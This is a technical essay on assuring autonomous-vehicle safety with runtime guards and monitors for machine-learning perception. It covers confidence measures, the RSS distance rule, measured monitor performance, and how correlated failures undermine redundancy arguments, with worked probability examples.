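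Salako and Muhammad illustrate the checker's work with an invented log of six decisions. In one, the vehicle is travelling at 14.9 metres per second (54 km/h) with another road user 23.1 metres ahead, and the gap is closing at 7.5 metres per second. At that rate, the gap would close in about three seconds. The checker receives the vehicle's state, the track of the object ahead and the proposed path, and intervenes. A selector then discards the proposal and switches to the fallback.

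Analysts cannot judge from the outcome whether the intervention was necessary, because the braking changed the outcome. They have to reconstruct, from data recorded before the intervention, what the vehicle would have done if the checker had allowed the proposal. In this case the vehicle would have broken its safety condition, so the intervention was correct. At the next decision, with a gap of 22.4 metres, the checker intervenes again, but the reconstruction shows no need for it, so this is a false alarm. Two decisions later, at 20.9 metres, the checker allows a proposal that proves unsafe, which is a miss. The gaps in these situations differ by less than three metres, and the reconstruction relies on a model of how other road users would have behaved.

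Bloomfield and colleagues list stopping as one of several recovery actions, along with correcting the vehicle's course, continuing at reduced speed or capability, and pausing in a safe state from which the vehicle can resume. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) arranges such actions in layers. After a brief failure, the vehicle continues along its last planned path, and if that path is no longer safe, it switches to a fail-safe one. Nothing checks the last layer, because the vehicle has no further fallback. *AutoAgent0* (2026) has the same gap, since the vehicle brakes when no path passes verification, and braking lacks the assurance of a verified path. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the last resort is safe where the vehicle will use it. This evidence has to cover when and how the vehicle stops, because *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026)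 cites research showing that both affect safety after a fault.

### Environment, health and behaviour

Bloomfield and colleagues' template surrounds a learned sensor with three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks whether the input resembles the conditions the developers trained the component for. Some differences are easy to detect. For instance, a light sensor can detect when it is too dark for a camera. Subtler differences require a statistical measure, and one candidate is learned confidence.

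For this measure, the developers give a neural network a second output. Besides its usual prediction p, it produces a number c between 0 and 1. During training, they score a mixture of the prediction and the true answer y:

p′ = cp + (1 − c)y.

A low c moves the scored answer towards the truth and so reduces the penalty for a mistake. A second penalty, with weight k, rises as c falls, which keeps the network from always producing a low c. Suppose both penalties are logarithmic and k is 0.5. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2, its total penalty is 1.33 at c = 0.9 and 0.88 at c = 0.3, so low confidence gives the smaller total. If it gives the true class 0.95, the totals are 0.10 and 0.62, so high confidence does. The network therefore learns to produce a low c for images on which it tends to be wrong.

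An environment guard separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In the experiments that Bloomfield and colleagues review, a threshold on c did this effectively. But c comes from the same network as the prediction, so it offers little independent evidence about that network's state. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore add a health guard, which checks for signs that the component is under stress.

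Attribution-based confidence suits this second job. It leaves the network unchanged and tests how stable its answer is:

1. Calculate how much each feature of the input, such as a pixel, contributed to the answer, compared with a baseline input such as an all-black image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by replacing some features with their baseline values, choosing most often the features to which the answer is most sensitive.
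3. Run the network on the copies. The confidence is the share of them that receive the original answer.

If the network still classifies 93 of 100 altered images of a stop sign as a stop sign, the confidence is 0.93. A low value suggests that the input lies near a boundary between classes, where a little noise could change the answer. The method makes a poor environment guard because a network can be consistently wrong. It might label every altered image of an animal absent from its training data as a bicycle, which would give a confidence of 1. Some experiments suggest that the method also detects unfamiliar inputs, but Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that it would do so in every application.

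Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors, so they recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, build a monitor that estimates a component's accuracy. They add haze and blur of varying strength to images of German road signs, measure a sign classifier's accuracy at each combination, and train a second network to recognise the accuracy band from the image. In their example, the vehicle drives normally above 70% accuracy and slows down between 40% and 70%, which gives it more time to gather images. Below 40%, it stops or hands over to a person.

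A behaviour guard checks whether a value or command is within permitted limits, such as a maximum speed that is lower in bad weather. It works best where engineers can define normal behaviour. A detector's raw output is harder to check this way because it can change sharply after a tiny change in the image and still stay within any reasonable limits.

### A rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye's engineers published in 2017, sets such limits for driving in mathematical form. Its rule for following another vehicle gives a minimum distance:

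d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂.

Here v₁ is the speed of the following vehicle and v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The follower takes a response time ρ, during which it might still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b₁ or more. The vehicle ahead might brake at up to b₂. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

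In the decision from the log, v₁ is 14.9 and v₂ is 7.4 metres per second. Assume a response time of 0.5 seconds, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. The minimum distance is then

7.45 + 0.25 + 31.6 − 3.4 = 35.9 metres.

The actual gap is 23.1 metres, so the vehicle must brake. If the developer can count on braking of 6 m/s², the minimum gap drops to about 25 metres, so it depends heavily on the assumed values. With the original values, the rule would require braking at all six decisions in the log, although three needed no intervention. The rule is stricter because it accounts for the possibility that the vehicle ahead could brake as hard as possible at any moment.

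Such a rule is simple enough to verify thoroughly, but it assumes that perception's output is correct. If perception reported that the vehicle ahead was travelling at 14.9 metres per second instead of 7.4, the calculated minimum distance would fall by about 10 metres. If the detector missed that vehicle, the rule could not calculate a minimum distance for it. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors often make this assumption, and they argue for monitors designed specifically to catch perception errors.

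### Measured performance of monitors

Most perception monitors are neural networks, but Bloomfield and colleagues exclude machine learning from the guards in their template so that engineers can verify them. The case for a learned monitor therefore depends on its measured performance, and recent results are modest.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, attached a monitor to CenterPoint, a detector that works from lidar. The monitor reads the signals inside the detector, summarises them with statistics such as the mean and maximum, and passes four successive summaries, covering 1.5 seconds, to a small network. The network estimates the probability that the detector has missed a road user in a strip up to 50 metres ahead. In 918 of 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, the detector had missed at least one. The best version of the monitor performed as follows:

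| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Share of sound frames that it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | at least 92% |

At the 80% setting, the monitor would flag about 730 flawed frames and 2,560 sound ones in 50 minutes of driving. Only 22% of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% for random alarms. A version that used one frame at a time instead of several did worse, flagging 82% of sound frames at the 95% setting. Yatbaz and colleagues propose the monitor as a supporting signal that takes little compute and say it should not raise alarms on its own.

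A monitor that checks the planned path has done better. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained RiskMonitor to predict whether a planner's next three seconds of driving would bring the vehicle too close to another road user. The stronger of its two versions combines the planner's internal signals with the predicted positions of other road users relative to the planned path. They connected the monitor to UniAD, a public driving system, in a simulator that stages dangerous situations. When the monitor raised an alarm, the vehicle braked to a stop.

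| Position of the hazard | Collisions without the monitor | Collisions with the monitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, ahead | 36.6% | 0.6% | 98% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 14.8% | 79% |
| Oncoming | 85.2% | 55.6% | 35% |
| Average | 63.9% | 23.7% | 63% |

The last column is a rough estimate of the guard's coverage in these tests. Coverage, like a failure rate, depends on the operational profile. For example, the 63% would fall to 35% on a road where oncoming traffic was the only hazard.

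Xiong and colleagues measured false alarms on ordinary recorded driving, using four planners, because their simulator contained only dangerous situations and so could not be used to measure needless braking. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor caught 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan came within a metre of another road user, and with one every 30 seconds it caught 71% to 84%. An operator would want closer to one false alarm an hour, but the test recordings total 50 minutes, which is too short to show how the monitor would perform at that setting.

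By contrast, *REACT* (2025) reports a collision-warning system that had no misses or false alarms in tests of car-following, cut-ins, vehicles approaching from behind and intersection conflicts. The system responded in 35 to 50 milliseconds. But perfect scores in staged tests are weak evidence of a very low failure rate. By the reasoning in the RAND calculation, even 100 tests without a miss would show only that the miss rate is at most 3%, with 95% confidence.

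### Misses against false alarms

Every guard has a threshold for acting. Lowering it produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and either error can hurt people. Suppose a false alarm makes a vehicle travelling at 14.9 metres per second brake hard. A driver behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, needs a gap of at least 22 metres to avoid a collision.

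Dangerous situations are rare, so even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than genuine ones. Salako and Muhammad imagine a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. At that rate, a guard making ten decisions a second at 25 miles per hour would raise a false alarm about every 17 miles. A vehicle that needed emergency braking once in 10,000 miles would then brake needlessly about 575 times for each real emergency, or fewer if false alarms came in runs. If one needless braking in 1,000 led to a rear-end collision, the guard would cause more than half as many collisions as it could prevent.

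Adding sensors can increase unnecessary braking. In a talk summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, Mobileye's chief executive said that a vehicle that brakes whenever its camera, radar or lidar indicates a hazard is less likely to miss one, but about three times as likely to brake without cause.

A guard can also make a vehicle safer but stop it too often to be useful. Bloomfield and colleagues describe experiments in which road-sign classifiers could decline to answer when their confidence was low. Some methods kept confident errors below 0.1% of images while giving confident correct answers on more than 80%. Such a classifier might still decline almost one image in five, and a vehicle that stopped each time would hardly move. *The Safety Shell* (2023) concludes from a survey that existing online checks cannot add enough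 safety without seriously reducing the vehicle's ability to continue its journey. It proposes several driving channels and a method of choosing among them, so that the vehicle does not have to stop every time one channel fails a check. In numerical case studies, this design was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept the vehicle driving itself more of the time.

### Doubts about guards and the answers to them

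Bloomfield and colleagues list defeaters for guards, one of which is that a guard may respond too late. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) calculates how much time is available when a car has stopped ahead. The tracker loses the car after the detector misses it in nine frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 20 frames a second, the whole sequence takes 0.7 seconds. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest simplifying the guard and having it raise an alert when it is falling behind. These measures help with computing time, but computing is already fast. The final stage of the TRIM monitor takes 0.16 milliseconds. The measures help less when a hazard appears too late for braking to work, which may be part of the reason so many collisions with oncoming vehicles remained in the simulator. A lower speed would help more with such hazards.

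The vehicle may also leave its permitted conditions without any guard detecting it. To address this, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend defining the conditions precisely, testing at their limits, restricting where the vehicle operates, and explicitly claiming in the safety case that the vehicle can detect when it has left them. Restricting location is the most dependable of these, because a vehicle can check from its position whether it is still inside a given city. Weather and visibility are harder to check. For example, the monitor of Vardal and colleagues is trained only on the kinds of degradation that its developers thought to simulate.

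A guard that shares inputs with the component it checks may also fail when the component does. The monitor of Vardal and colleagues receives the same images as the sign classifier, while those of Yatbaz and Xiong use internal signals from the system they are checking. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on recorded driving, between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. At the same false-alarm rate, a version of RiskMonitor without the position data caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others. In one simulated run, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, the monitor gave no warning, and the vehicle crashed. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input and a separate computer. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) goes further, with two completely separate driving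 systems. Without such separation, the developer has to allow for some dependence when calculating how often guard and component fail together.

Finally, a guard may rely on a confidence score that nobody has validated. The value c in learned confidence is not a probability, so c = 0.9 does not mean that the network is right 90% of the time. Developers must find a new threshold by testing whenever they change the model. The score from a YOLO detector combines the chance that an object is present with the accuracy of the box around it, so a score of 50% could reflect doubt that the object exists, a poorly fitting box, or both.

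Bloomfield and colleagues propose independent review and analysis as the remedy, and a test by Yatbaz and colleagues shows why it matters. Yatbaz's group used low detector confidence as a warning that the detector had missed something, and it performed worse than chance. They think this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which tends to raise the frame's highest confidence score. A guard relying on this score would have been least likely to warn of a miss in crowded scenes, where the detector missed the most.

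## How component and guard failures combine

A developer who knows how often the component leaves the vehicle in a hazardous situation, and how often the guard averts one, has an obvious way to estimate the accident rate:

accident rate = rate of hazardous situations left by the component × (1 − coverage).

With one hazardous situation in 10,000 miles and guard coverage of 99.9%, the vehicle would have one accident in 10 million miles. This calculation is attractive because it saves testing. By the reasoning in the RAND calculation, showing this rate directly would take about 30 million miles without an accident. Showing the two factors separately would take only about 30,000 miles without a hazardous situation and 3,000 staged hazards without a miss by the guard, although two claims at 95% confidence give only 90% confidence in both together.

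Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe this argument and call it "illusory", because the guard's coverage depends on the component it guards. The formula, which multiplies the chance of a hazard by the chance of an accident given that hazard, is correct. But the developer has to measure coverage on the situations that this particular component leaves for the guard to handle, in the proportions in which they occur.

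RiskMonitor averted 98% of simulated collisions with stationary hazards, 79% of those from the side and 35% of those with oncoming traffic, so its overall coverage depends on the mix of hazards it faces. Suppose a component leaves 100 hazardous situations per million miles, of which 80 involve a stationary object, 10 come from the side and 10 are oncoming. With RiskMonitor as the guard, about 10 end in a collision, so coverage is 90%. Retraining the component then cuts the stationary hazards to 10 and leaves the others unchanged. Multiplying the remaining 30 hazards by the old miss rate gives three collisions per million miles. The correct figure is nearly nine, because two thirds of the remaining hazards are of the kinds that the guard handles less well. Coverage has fallen to 71%, although the guard has not changed. Terrosi and colleagues found the same effect in simulated driving.

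### Easy and hard demands

Component failures are rare, so developers may have too few of them to measure the guard's coverage. They could instead test the guard on demands in general and multiply its failure probability by the component's, but this is right only if the guard is no more likely to fail on demands where the component fails than on any others. For example, if the component and the guard each fail on one demand in 1,000, multiplying gives one joint failure in a million demands.

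Eckhardt and Lee published a probability model in 1985 that explains why this is unlikely, and Littlewood and Miller generalised it in 1989. Both models rest on the idea that demands differ in difficulty, which is the probability that a system fails on a given demand. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, set the idea out for a nuclear reactor's protection system, whose demands fall into a small number of types. Let fᵢ be the share of demands that are of type i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that the component and the guard fail on a demand of that type. If the two fail independently within each type, then

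P(both fail) = Σ fᵢaᵢbᵢ = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive when demands that are hard for the component also tend to be hard for the guard. A component failure is then a sign that the demand is probably hard, so the guard is more likely to fail too.

In the example, suppose that the hardest 1% of demands account for most of the failures:

| Demands | Share | Component fails | Guard fails | Both fail |
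|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 1% | 9% | 9% | 0.81% |
| All others | 99% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0081% |

The component and guard fail together on about 8 demands in 100,000, some 80 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If the vehicle meets a demand every 1,000 miles, it has a joint failure about every 12 million miles instead of every billion. The guard succeeds on 99.9% of all demands, but its coverage, which is its success rate on demands where the component fails, is only 92%.

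Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that separate teams write by the same process, so that the same demands are hard for all of them. The covariance between two programs' difficulties is then a variance, which cannot be negative, so the probability that both fail is at least the product of their separate failure probabilities. Littlewood and Miller allowed the development processes to differ, so that a demand could be harder for one system than for the other. If one system is equally likely to fail on every demand, the product is exact, however much the other varies. The covariance can also be negative. If the demands hardest for a camera-based component were easy for a radar-based guard, so that the guard failed on only one in 10,000 of them, the probability of joint failure would drop to about a fifth of the product.

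Developers seldom know both sets of difficulties. Bishop and colleagues show what developers can claim if they know only one. The method takes the average failure probability of the less understood system and assigns as much of it as possible to the type of demand on which the other system does worst, then to the next worst, until none is left. Suppose testers know how the guard's failures divide between hard and easy demands, but only that the component fails on one demand in 1,000. In the worst case, all of the component's failures occur on the hard demands, and the joint probability is 0.001 × 0.09, or 9 in 100,000, which is only slightly above the true figure in the example.

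The bound assumes that demands of one type are equally hard, which is more plausible for reactors than for driving. "Heavy rain" covers many situations, and if the component and guard both fail on the worst of them, their failures are correlated within that type and the bound can be too low. Without any knowledge of the types, the only safe bound is the smaller of the two failure probabilities. Here that is one in 1,000, which gives the guard no credit.

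### Five sensors and a vote

The same problem arises when a vehicle combines several sensors. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five independent sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, and state that the majority verdict has a precision and recall of 0.991. For recall, the arithmetic is correct. The majority misses an object only if at least three of the sensors do, which has a probability of

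10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

Now suppose that each sensor misses an object 55% of the time in the 10% of scenes that are hard, and 5% of the time in the other 90%. Each sensor's recall is still 0.9.

| Misses | One sensor misses | Majority misses | All five miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Concentrated in hard scenes | 10% | 6.0% | 0.5% |

The vote now misses about seven times as many objects as the calculation for independent sensors predicts. In the hard scenes it misses 59% of objects, which is more than a single sensor would miss. Reacting whenever any sensor reports an object would reduce the misses but cause more false alarms. This rule would still miss 500 times as many objects as it would with independent sensors.

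The calculation does not establish the same figure for precision. A precision of 0.9 means one in ten of a sensor's reports is false, but it does not determine how often several sensors make the same false report. Suppose each sensor correctly reports 900 of 1,000 objects and also makes 100 false reports. If no two false reports coincide, a majority vote rejects them all and its precision is 1. If the same reflections cause the same 100 false reports in every sensor, the vote accepts all 100 along with about 991 true reports, and its precision is 0.91.

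Bloomfield and colleagues do ask for evidence of independence. The developer has to identify possible sources of systematic error, such as gaps in the training data, and argue that they do not occur. Another of their example claims is that two cameras, each with a recall of 0.85, will both miss a vehicle 2% of the time, which is again the product of the individual miss rates. They add that the figure depends on weather, time of day and speed, and that developers should use the worst case if possible. If a fifth of the scenes were hard, with the same miss rates as before (55% in hard scenes and 5% in the others), both cameras would miss the vehicle about 6% of the time.

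Using different types of sensor should help, because different factors affect their performance. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera-based and three lidar-based detectors on pedestrians in the nuScenes recordings. Distance and apparent size mattered more for the cameras, while the pedestrian's speed and other attributes mattered more for lidar. The three camera-based detectors also had difficulty with very similar cases, so adding a second camera network is likely to help less than adding a lidar.

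*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues for two separate sensing channels, each able to keep the vehicle safe if mud covers a lens or metal plates on the road confuse a radar. It describes the channels as both redundant and independent. The claim of redundancy is plausible, but the claim of independence is weaker, because a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is hard for both channels to see. Some faults can also affect several sensors at once. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software can freeze or delay sensor data before the vehicle combines it, and calibration errors can make objects appear in the wrong place while every sensor still seems healthy.

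### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of whether failures are independent used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases.

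At those failure rates, independent programs would have produced about 126 cases on which two or more failed. There were actually 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more, and eight programs failed together on two of them. The excess was much greater for some pairs. One program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all 323 cases that one from the University of Virginia failed on. The Californian program failed on fewer than one case in 1,000, but as a guard for the Virginian program it would have failed every time it was needed.

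About half of the faults involved two or more programs and came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a line.

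Knight and Leveson acknowledge testing only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They do not rule out using several versions, but conclude that engineers must include dependence in the calculation. The results fit the difficulty model well, since parts of the problem were hard for everybody. The question has become practical again because language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this.

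### Shared errors in neural networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured the correlation between the errors of networks that classify small images. They varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights, but the correlation was still close to 0.60 between the most diverse networks.

For rare failures, a much smaller correlation is enough to spoil the product. If two systems each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

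p² + ρp(1 − p).

In the example with hard demands, joint failures were 80 times as frequent as the product of the two failure rates, but the correlation was only 0.08. If the correlation were 0.60 and the component and guard each still failed on one demand in 1,000, they would fail together on six demands in 10,000. The guard would then catch only 40% of the component's failures.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained groups of up to five networks with a penalty for making the same errors. This reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, though some remained. The experiments used academic image collections, and a road vehicle's sensors may differ from one another more than the views did.

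Studies of language models also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one collection of results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, so improving two systems may make them less diverse. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) trained small classifiers to judge from a model's internal signals whether a statement is true. Disagreement between two such classifiers exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors, and pairing models from different families barely helped.

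The main attraction of redundancy for safety cases is the testing it would save, and this saving nearly disappears if failures are correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues consider a target of one fatal accident caused by perception per 5 billion kilometres, a twentieth of the rate they use for German drivers. A direct test would take 15 billion kilometres without such an accident. Two independent subsystems could each have a much higher failure rate, and testing them separately would take about half a million kilometres in all. Adding a correlation to their calculation gives the following distances:

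| Correlation between failures | Total test distance for two subsystems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 million km |
| 0.001 | 37 million km |
| 0.01 | 370 million km |
| 0.60 | 22 billion km |

At a correlation of 0.60, testing the subsystems separately takes longer than testing the whole system. The table also treats the correlation as known.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the Mobileye paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, reduces the test data needed in this way. It assumes that sensing subsystems make the same dangerous error at most c times as often as the product of their individual error rates predicts, for some constant c. About 100,000 test examples for each subsystem can then replace about a billion for the whole system. The paper considers the assumption likely to hold because it treats missed dangers and false alarms separately. But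 a moderate c is a strong assumption when failures are rare. If two subsystems each fail once in 100,000 examples and always fail together, c is 100,000.

Checking the independence assumption requires enough examples to observe joint failures, which is the original problem again. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently when failure rates are very low. They also found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

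### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is sound. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where two systems can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it free of faults, and it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. Its engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults, though an assessor could not be certain.

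Littlewood and Rushby call such a system possibly perfect. Perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in use. It may still depart from its detailed specification in ways that do no harm. Let pA be the probability that the component fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the guard is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system survives a demand if the component succeeds or the guard is perfect. It can fail only if the component fails and the guard is imperfect.
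2. An imperfect guard might still work on this demand. Littlewood and Rushby ignore that possibility and assume that it fails whenever the component does.
3. Whether the guard is imperfect does not depend on the demand, so the two probabilities multiply:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

Only the third step fails for two ordinary systems. If the component fails, the demand is probably a hard one, and an ordinary guard is more likely to fail on it. But whether the guard contains a fault does not depend on how hard the demand is. In the terms of the difficulty model, Littlewood and Rushby replace a failure probability that varies between demands with a quantity that does not, so the covariance is zero.

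If the component fails on one demand in 1,000 and the guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. This is eight times better than the result for the guard in the earlier example, which succeeded on 99.9% of demands. However, the bound averages over the assessor's uncertainty about the guard, which has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of being imperfect, in which case it may be useless. Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, so a useless guard would leave the whole fleet without protection.

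### Doubts that affect both

The assessor does not know pA and pB exactly, and beliefs about them may be linked. For example, a component failure in testing might suggest that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on the guard as well. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links can come only from causes common to both systems, and they reserve a probability C for these. If a common cause is present, they assume that the system fails on every demand. The bound becomes

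C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's probabilities, in the absence of a common cause, that the component fails and that the guard is imperfect.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, borrowing from a British nuclear guideline that limits how low an assessor may set the probability of common-cause faults. With 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB, the system fails on about 2 demands in 100,000. For a vehicle that needs emergency braking once in 10,000 miles, this would mean one failure to brake in an emergency every 500 million miles. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works the same example with a PB of 10⁻³. This makes the guard ten times less likely to be imperfect, but reduces the failure rate only to 1.1 in 100,000, because C now accounts for most of it.

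Littlewood and Rushby consider values of PB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a very simple guard whose developers have proved its code correct. A single failure in the final testing disproves the claim of perfection, and the developers must then replace the guard entirely. They admit that nobody has experience in estimating such probabilities, and this is probably the weakest point of the method.

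Littlewood and Povyakalo offer an alternative that doesn't require the assessor to describe how the beliefs about pA and pB are linked. The assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. But this leaves up to 15% doubt, and if the claim is false, the system could be much less reliable than claimed.

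### False activations

A perfect guard must also avoid acting without cause, and this requires a separate claim. The component's reliability does not help here, since the guard can act at any moment of normal driving. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of false activations by

M₂ + F × PB₂,

where PB₂ is the probability that the guard is imperfect in this respect, F is its rate of false activations if it is, and M₂ is the rate due to mechanisms that it shares with the component. Suppose PB₂ is one in 1,000 and an imperfect guard brakes needlessly once in 1,000 miles. Even if M₂ is zero, the expected rate is one needless braking in a million miles. To find the total risk, the developer multiplies the rates of missed hazards and false activations by the harm that each does, and adds the results.

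Two aircraft incidents show the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 stalled and rolled rapidly. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data, so the real roll triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks still held plenty. One computer monitored the fuel level independently, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms.

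The monitor's software did not fail in either case. The designers of the first monitor chose a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect, and the designers of the second made the alarm depend on the system it was meant to check. Proving the code correct would not have revealed either problem.

### Quasi-perfect guards

Testing provides little support for a claim that a guard is perfect. A million demands without a failure are consistent with a perfect guard, but also with one that fails once in 100 million demands. If the assessor can say little about the prior, the least favourable one assigns the probability that the guard is imperfect to such tiny failure probabilities. Confidence in perfection then does not grow, however many tests the guard passes.

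Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, therefore ask for less. They call a guard quasi-perfect if its failure probability is at most some very small number, here written δ. With pB now the probability that the guard is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

δ(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The first term covers a quasi-perfect guard, which ensures that the system cannot fail more often than δ. The second covers any other guard, which is again assumed to be useless. Setting δ to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's result.

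The developer chooses δ so that a quasi-perfect guard will probably never fail in service. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor that makes 100 demands on its protection system in 50 years, for which a δ of about 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure. A vehicle fleet needs a much smaller δ because it meets many more demands. A thousand vehicles that each drive 50,000 miles a year for ten years, with an emergency every 10,000 miles, meet 50,000 demands, so δ would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the same chance of no failure.

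Testing can now raise confidence, though slowly. For example, Zhao and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁶ and assume at least a 22% chance that a program is perfect, because six of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs never failed. The bound on the probability that the guard is not quasi-perfect is still 74% after 100,000 demands without a failure, and falls to 0.014% after ten million. If an emergency occurs once every 10,000 miles, even 100,000 demands would take a billion miles of driving, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

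The remaining doubt also matters more than the claimed bounds. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻², with a δ of 10⁻⁷. The system's failure probability is then below 2 × 10⁻⁷ with at least 90% confidence. But its expected value could be as high as 5%, because nothing limits the failure probability if the bounds on pA and pB are wrong. If the assessor is also certain that pA is at most 10⁻³ and pB at most 10⁻¹, the expected value is at most about 5 in a million. A safety case therefore needs a firm upper limit on each probability as well as a favourable estimate.

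### Can a driving guard be perfect?

A reactor's shutdown system reads temperatures and pressures, but a guard that prevents collisions needs a perception system to locate other road users. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that guards built on driving rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rely on input from such a system, so proving their calculations correct is not enough.

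Littlewood and Rushby accept this limit. How well a monitored property matches the event it stands for varies from one demand to the next, so they measure it as reliability and not as perfection. Their formula for a system that operates continuously has no term for this mismatch, but it does allow for sensors and other mechanisms that component and guard share:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + FA × PB₁.

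M₁ is the rate of failures due to these shared mechanisms. FA is the component's rate of other dangerous failures, and PB₁ is the probability that the guard is imperfect at detecting them. Suppose the component fails dangerously once in 10,000 miles and PB₁ is one in 1,000. If the component and guard share no failure mechanisms, the bound is one undetected failure in 10 million miles. If 1% of the component's dangerous failures come from a sensor it shares with the guard, the bound rises to one in about 900,000 miles, and the guard's near-perfect logic hardly affects the result.

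Supporters of guards can reply that the guard has a narrower task than the component. It only has to detect that something solid occupies the space ahead, not recognise a cyclist or predict where she will go. *Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a monitor that only verifies the main perception system's results, and puts its misses below 0.2% and its false alarms below 2%. An earlier design used lidar to map occupied areas around the vehicle. It found and corrected the main system's misses, but needed a lot of computing power.

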